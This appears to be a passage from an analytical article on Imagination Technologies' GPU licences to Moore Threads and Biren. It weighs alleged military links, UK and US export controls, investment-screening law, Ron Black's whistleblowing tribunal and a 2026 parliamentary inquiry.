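Imagination has reportedly ended its licences with Moore Threads and Biren. Firstpost goes further than the Guardian's original report by attributing this to the company. The licences had apparently ended by December 2024. The October 2023 blacklisting is the obvious reason, but Imagination could have ended them earlier or at different times.

Ending a licence stops the supply of new designs, corrections and support. Usually, the customer must also return or destroy confidential documents and can't start new chips with the licensed technology, although contracts often let it keep selling existing chips. This is a serious problem for a customer with a standard licence, but an architecture licensee whose engineers understand the design can carry on.

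Those engineers keep the knowledge they gained. The law may forbid them to use particular secrets or patented methods, but someone has to discover that use, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a chip, and then sue. Moore Threads stated in November 2025 that there were no actual or potential disputes over its main assets, including its patents. Imagination either sees nothing to object to or has chosen not to pursue the matter. Its owners, whose money comes from the Chinese state, may for that reason not want to sue a company that the Chinese government wants to succeed.

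### The alleged military links

UKCT also argues that Imagination's technology could reach the Chinese military. Imagination denied that it made the deals to serve state or military uses and said it had complied with export law. That denial concerns intent, but technology sold in good faith to a civilian customer can still end up in a weapon, so the links to the military need checking whatever the company's motives.

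UKCT's evidence on Moore Threads concerns Liu Shanshan, whom it describes as a shareholder and executive director. It says she is also a director of Beijing Runyu Information Technology, a GPU company that has supplied products to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC). CASC is a major arms manufacturer in which China Reform has a stake.

Moore Threads confirms part of this in its prospectus but describes Liu's role differently. She is the wife of the founder, Zhang Jianzhong, who controlled the company through her shares. She was its registered chair until December 2023, but Moore Threads says she never worked there and signed documents as Zhang directed. She transferred all her shares to him without payment in November 2023, a month after the blacklisting and a year before UKCT's report.

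The company also says that she had neither the skills nor the experience to manage a GPU business, which seems inconsistent with her apparent seat on the board of another, Runyu. Her position there may also have been nominal, or the two companies may have different directors with the same name.

If she is the same person, UKCT has shown a personal connection between Moore Threads and a supplier to CASC. To show military use, it would need evidence that Runyu sold CASC something containing Moore Threads' technology, that this technology came from Imagination, and that CASC used it for military work, since CASC also builds civilian rockets and satellites. The sales would also have to date from 2021 or later, because nothing Runyu sold before then could have contained a Moore Threads GPU.

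The prospectus reveals a larger link with Liu's family. Relatives of hers control a supplier that accounted for 29% of Moore Threads' purchases in 2024. But Moore Threads was buying equipment and services, so these purchases are not evidence of who ended up with the GPUs.

UKCT describes Biren as "part-owned by the Russian government" because the Russia-China Investment Fund invested in it. The fund is a joint project of Russian and Chinese state investors, so the description is correct, though a stake of any size would make it so. Biren's largest shareholder before the flotation was its founder, with 17.73%, so the fund's stake must have been smaller than that, and the Russian share of it smaller still. Owning shares doesn't entitle an investor to a company's designs, and the stake isn't evidence that Biren sent chips to Russia.

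The blacklisting is more serious evidence, since the US government may have had information that UKCT lacked, but accounts of the reasons for it differ. Firstpost writes that the two companies were involved in developing technology for the Chinese military, while Jon Peddie Research refers only to "potential military use", which almost any powerful GPU has.

A customer list would be the most direct way to check, but Moore Threads' prospectus does not name most of its customers. In the first half of 2025, four customers identified only by letters accounted for 95% of the company's main revenue. One is a distributor, so even knowing its name wouldn't show who uses the GPUs.

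## Export controls, investment law and the political inquiries

Most of the laws that would now restrict Imagination's Chinese licences took effect after the deals. The online magazine UnHerd dates the technology transfers to 2020 and 2021. The contracts aren't public, so the exact dates are unknown, and a difference of one day could determine whether one of the laws applies.

| Date | Event | What it meant for the licences |
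| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 June 2020 | Founding of Moore Threads | Its licence can't be older than this |
| 12 November 2020 | Start of the period that the National Security and Investment Act covers | Ministers could later review licences granted from this day on |
| 2020 and 2021 | Reported transfers | Britain controlled listed technology but had no military end-use rule for China |
| 4 January 2022 | The Act takes effect | Ministers can begin reviews |
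| 19 May 2022 | Britain extends its military end-use rule to China | The rule covers anything sent from then on |
| 7 October 2022 | The US restricts powerful AI chips for China | Imagination's own designs were well below the threshold |
| 17 October 2023 | The US puts Moore Threads and Biren on its Entity List | Much foreign chip technology now needs a US licence |
| 1 April 2024 | Britain controls more semiconductor technology | Probably little effect on GPU designs |

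Export law applies to each transfer, not just to the original contract. If Imagination signed a licence in 2021 and sent the customer a new document in June 2022, the rules in force in June 2022 applied to that document.

### What Britain controlled

In 2020 a British company needed government permission to export anything on the dual-use list, which covers civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Emailing a file abroad counted as an export. One entry, 3E002, covered technology for developing certain processor cores, including those that can do more than two 32-bit floating-point calculations at once in a vector unit. Any modern GPU does far more than that, but the entry refers to microprocessor cores and exempts "multimedia extensions", so it's arguable whether it covers GPUs. Imagination hasn't publicly explained how it classified its designs.

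British export controls could apply to licensed chip designs. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had not sold its most powerful server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse permission.

Technology that wasn't on the list could still need a licence, depending on its intended use. The rule on weapons of mass destruction applied to every country, but the rule on military end use applied only to certain countries under arms embargoes, and Britain didn't include China among them until 19 May 2022. At the same time, Britain widened the military end-use rule to cover items for use by armed forces, police or security services, if the government tells the exporter that a licence is needed. So even if UKCT is right about Moore Threads' links to an arms manufacturer, those links wouldn't have triggered the military end-use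 rule in 2021.

Export controls are harder to apply to teaching than to documents. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells, compared the British and American rules at a hearing on 19 May 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", which British rules don't necessarily cover. If an Imagination architect had explained a design to a Chinese engineer in Kings Langley, Britain would generally not have counted it as an export unless the architect knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction, though emailing the same explanation to Beijing could have required a licence.

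In April 2024, Britain added export controls on technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. Imagination mostly supplies its designs as code, which customers can turn into chips with different types of transistor, so these controls probably wouldn't have stopped the licences.

### When American rules apply to a British company

The US Commerce Department put Moore Threads, Biren and several of their subsidiaries on the Entity List on 17 October 2023. It said it did so because they were developing advanced computing chips, which can support AI for weapons and surveillance. The department didn't accuse either company of supplying the Chinese military, although some press reports implied that it had.

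Companies can still trade with a firm on the list, but they need a US licence to send it anything covered by US export rules. The department said it would normally refuse licences for these two firms. The rules can cover a British company's technology if it originated in the United States, if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value (usually 25% for exports to China), or if it was made using certain American technology or software.

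The use of American software probably matters most for Imagination. Nearly all chip designers use software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. The entries for Moore Threads and Biren carry a footnote that extends the licence requirement to foreign products made with specified kinds of American software, including much chip-design software. After October 2023 Imagination would therefore probably have needed a US licence to send either company a new GPU design, even if no American had worked on it. Doussin told the committee that the US government can see much better where sensitive items go because its rules, unlike Britain's, still apply to them abroad.

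The earlier American restrictions, from October 2022, depended on performance. They covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips very quickly and also met this condition:

TOPS × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

Imagination advertised 24 TOPS for the four-core BXT of 2020. Multiplied by 8 bits per operation, that gives a score of 192, or 4% of the threshold. Know-how for a customer's own, more powerful chip might still have been covered, if it fell under US rules at all. Adding the companies to the Entity List removed most of this uncertainty, because the list applies regardless of a chip's speed.

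As of late 2026, no British or American authority has publicly found that Imagination broke export law. The company told the BBC that it had always complied and that its technology is not used in military products. Imagination is in a good position to know whether it complied, but it is harder for a licensor to be sure how its technology is used, because its customers' chips may pass through several other companies before reaching their end users.

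### Could ministers have reviewed the licences?

The National Security and Investment Act became law in April 2021 and took effect on 4 January 2022. It lets ministers review deals going back to 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill. The Act does not cover Canyon Bridge's purchase of Imagination, which took place three years before that date.

In 2017, ministers could have used the Enterprise Act 2002, which let them intervene in large takeovers on national security grounds, but generally only within four months of the deal. That period had long passed by the board dispute of April 2020, when Breakingviews' *UK's inward M&A muddle comes home to roost* (2020) concluded that politicians had "limited grounds to intervene". The law firm Akin Gump's *Attempted Imagination Coup Triggers UK Push for More National Security Blocking Powers* (2020) linked the dispute to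 calls for a stronger law.

The new Act covers assets as well as companies. An asset can be an idea, a design, source code or any other information with economic value. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before. An architecture licence seems to fit this definition easily, and some standard licences may too.

Timing is therefore the main difficulty. Moore Threads was founded in June 2020 and started operating that October, but ministers could have reviewed its licence only if it was signed on or after 12 November 2020. Companies don't have to report asset deals, so ministers would also have had to learn of the licence some other way. They would then have had six months to start a review, within an overall limit of several years. The Guardian and UKCT made the licences public in December 2024, so that six-month period probably ended by June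 2025 at the latest.

The government publishes its final orders, which block a deal or impose conditions on it. No published order is known to concern these licences, so ministers either didn't review them or let them stand.

The government did stop a similar deal in July 2022, when Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, blocked the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The technology puts a small processor at each pixel of a camera sensor, so the sensor can process images itself. Kwarteng was concerned that someone could use it to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security. The government could block the deal over a possible military use without showing that the buyer intended one.

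By that standard, ministers could also have taken an interest in a GPU licence, although they might have decided that similar designs were already widely available. More importantly, Kwarteng acted before the university had handed over its technology, whereas Imagination's customers may already have had most of what they paid for when the Act took effect in January 2022. In that case, an order could have stopped only further support.

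### What a new buyer would face

Anyone buying more than 25% of Imagination today would almost certainly have to notify the government and wait for approval. The law requires this in a list of sensitive sectors, including computing hardware, which covers processor intellectual property. A deal completed without approval is legally void. The requirement applies to British and American buyers as well as Chinese ones.

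Officials have 30 working days to decide whether a deal needs a full review. The review can take another 30 working days, or 75 if they extend it. Ministers could then approve the purchase on conditions, such as keeping particular designs or engineers in Britain. Fortress would need the same approval before exchanging its loan for more than a quarter of the shares.

The Act might also cover a repeat of the events of April 2020. Ministers can review a deal that gives someone material influence over a company's policy, even if no shares change hands. The right to appoint half the board would probably count as material influence.

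### What the tribunal decided

Ron Black took Imagination, its American affiliate IMG Technologies LLC and the three Canyon Bridge directors to an employment tribunal over his dismissal. In a judgment dated 5 December 2024, the tribunal found that he was dismissed mainly for making protected disclosures (whistleblowing protected by law). *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* (Lennox, 2024) reports that the disclosures concerned the risks of moving the headquarters to China in return for investment. A whistleblower must reasonably believe that the information points to wrongdoing but doesn't have to prove it, so the finding doesn't establish that China Reform planned to take Imagination's technology.

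Black's account of the 2019 meeting in Beijing needs separate evidence for the same reason. He told the Business and Trade Committee that China Reform arranged to see him in a teahouse late on a Sunday night, without Canyon Bridge. He said this was odd because he normally met investors about once a year, with the fund's managers, for a half-hour presentation. He says China Reform offered him a lot of money to move the engineers' knowledge to China, and that he later testified about this to the tribunal. The tribunal's written reasons on compensation contain no finding about the meeting.

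The Employment Tribunals found that pressure from China Reform contributed to Black's dismissal. Peter Kuo had wanted to dismiss Black for some time, partly because of what Black had disclosed about him, and John Kao had lost faith in Black. Ray Bingham was willing to keep him but, according to the tribunal's reasons, eventually joined the other two to hold the board together and "also due to pressure from China Reform". The reasons don't describe the pressure, but the finding is much better evidence than Black's word alone. It is hard to square with what Bingham told MPs a few weeks after the dismissal, that the investors had no say in governance.

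The tribunal also gave secondary reasons for Black's dismissal. He had coordinated the executives' resignations and brought the company bad publicity and outside scrutiny. The tribunal held him 20% to blame.

On 26 January 2026 the Employment Tribunals awarded Black US$1,997,257. The main parts were $708,549 for lost pay and notice, and about $583,000 for bonuses. The bonuses included $333,333 for a one-in-three chance that he would have received $1 million for the Apple deal. He also received £27,000 for injury to feelings and £50,500 because the company had dismissed his wife. The tribunal set the £50,500 at half of what she would have earned in six months.

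The tribunal added 25% to the dollar amounts because Imagination had followed no disciplinary procedure, then reduced the result by 20% for Black's share of the blame. These adjustments cancel out, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The separate items total roughly $1.4 million, so most of the remaining $600,000 is presumably for tax, which the parties took into account when they agreed the final figure.

Black says he estimated his total loss at $257 million. He received less than 1% of that, mainly because the tribunal thought he would have left within six months anyway and limited his losses to that period. The size of the award therefore does not reliably indicate how serious his disclosures were.

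### The documents from the case

The Times, the Guardian and UKCT, none of them parties to the case, applied to the tribunal. UKCT wanted documents from the tribunal and had submitted a list in February 2025. The tribunal rejected its application in a judgment sent out on 29 April 2026. The next day UKCT asked the tribunal to reconsider, and Employment Judge Cowen refused on 8 May.

Someone outside a case who wants its documents has to explain how access would advance open justice, which broadly means helping the public understand and scrutinise how courts decide cases. According to the Employment Tribunals, UKCT instead wanted them for its research into the Chinese Communist Party and the technology industry. UKCT had also missed the hearing. Cowen accepted that the April judgment had wrongly criticised UKCT for not narrowing its request, but she didn't think this changed the result.

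Her decision in May deals only with UKCT, although it names both newspapers as applicants. They presumably wanted documents too, since Black told MPs eleven days later that some information remained unreleased "despite some journalists asking for it". The refusal leaves evidence that might help test UKCT's allegations out of public view, though it was unrelated to whether they were true.

### The 2026 parliamentary inquiry

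At the May hearing, Black told the MPs that the new British rules were "quite good" but that, judging by Imagination, follow-up was "pretty much non-existent". Before the board dispute became public, he had gone to his local MP, another MP known for being tough on China, and the intelligence agency GCHQ. He says none of them did anything. He approached them before the new Act existed, so his experience is better evidence of how few powers ministers had then than of how they use their current ones.

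Black also argued that two deals could each be legal and still together supply a military chip. In his hypothetical example, Imagination licenses a GPU design for consumer electronics, and a separate firm shows the same customer how to increase the chip's bandwidth and adapt it for military surveillance. He didn't claim that Imagination had done this.

Black's solution was to judge deals by their intention. The military end-use rule already does some of this, because it depends on how the customer will use the technology. But it works only if the exporter or the government knows about the intended use, and two suppliers may each know only half of the plan.

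Black was less reliable on the Lattice decision. He told the committee that the Americans had blocked the purchase with a "very damning note" about Canyon Bridge being an agent of the Chinese Communist Party. The US Treasury's public statement, which Datenna quotes, mentions Beijing's backing for the bid but doesn't call Canyon Bridge an agent. Black may have been recalling something he heard privately, since he says he later spoke to the Treasury.

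The official record does support his broader argument that the investors mattered more than the managers. The title of President Trump's order identifies the acquirer in the deal as China Venture Capital Fund Corporation, the state-backed company that also financed the purchase of Imagination.

The government has defended its system in general terms. Chris Bryant, the trade minister, told the committee on 30 June that investment screening was "very robust", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Business and Trade Committee* (2026). Kate Joseph, a senior official in his department, argued for judging each case separately because the benefits and security risks vary so much. Imagination didn't come up. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, gave a similar assurance in a written answer in November about Chinese state companies, published in UK Parliament's *China* (2026).

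The committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, accused successive governments of failing to show that they had done enough to protect national security (*Government has failed to deliver on China promises, says BIST Committee*, 2026). Its full report, published the same day, 2 November, recommended stronger powers for the "continuous review of foreign ownership" in strategic sectors. These powers could affect Imagination if they covered purchases made before November 2020. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute, who gave evidence alongside Black, wanted more flexibility to review old investments but warned that undoing them would bring "huge legal challenges".

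### Global Counsel and Peter Mandelson

Canyon Bridge hired the advisory firm Global Counsel in 2020 as public scrutiny of the board dispute grew, according to UnHerd. Peter Mandelson, a former Labour minister who later became ambassador to the United States, founded the firm. He denies any involvement in its work for Canyon Bridge, and the contract alone doesn't show that he worked on it.

It's also unclear what Global Counsel advised. Bingham told MPs in 2020 that political advisers were among those who objected to China Reform's four candidates. If he meant Global Counsel, the firm opposed the Chinese investor's wishes on at least that point.

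In May 2026, Observing China's *The Imagination Technologies Case and Lord Mandelson’s Vetting* drew new attention to the connection. The article credits the government with some progress since the "golden era" of relations with China, but argues that it still reacts far too slowly, taking years to respond to technology that changes in months.
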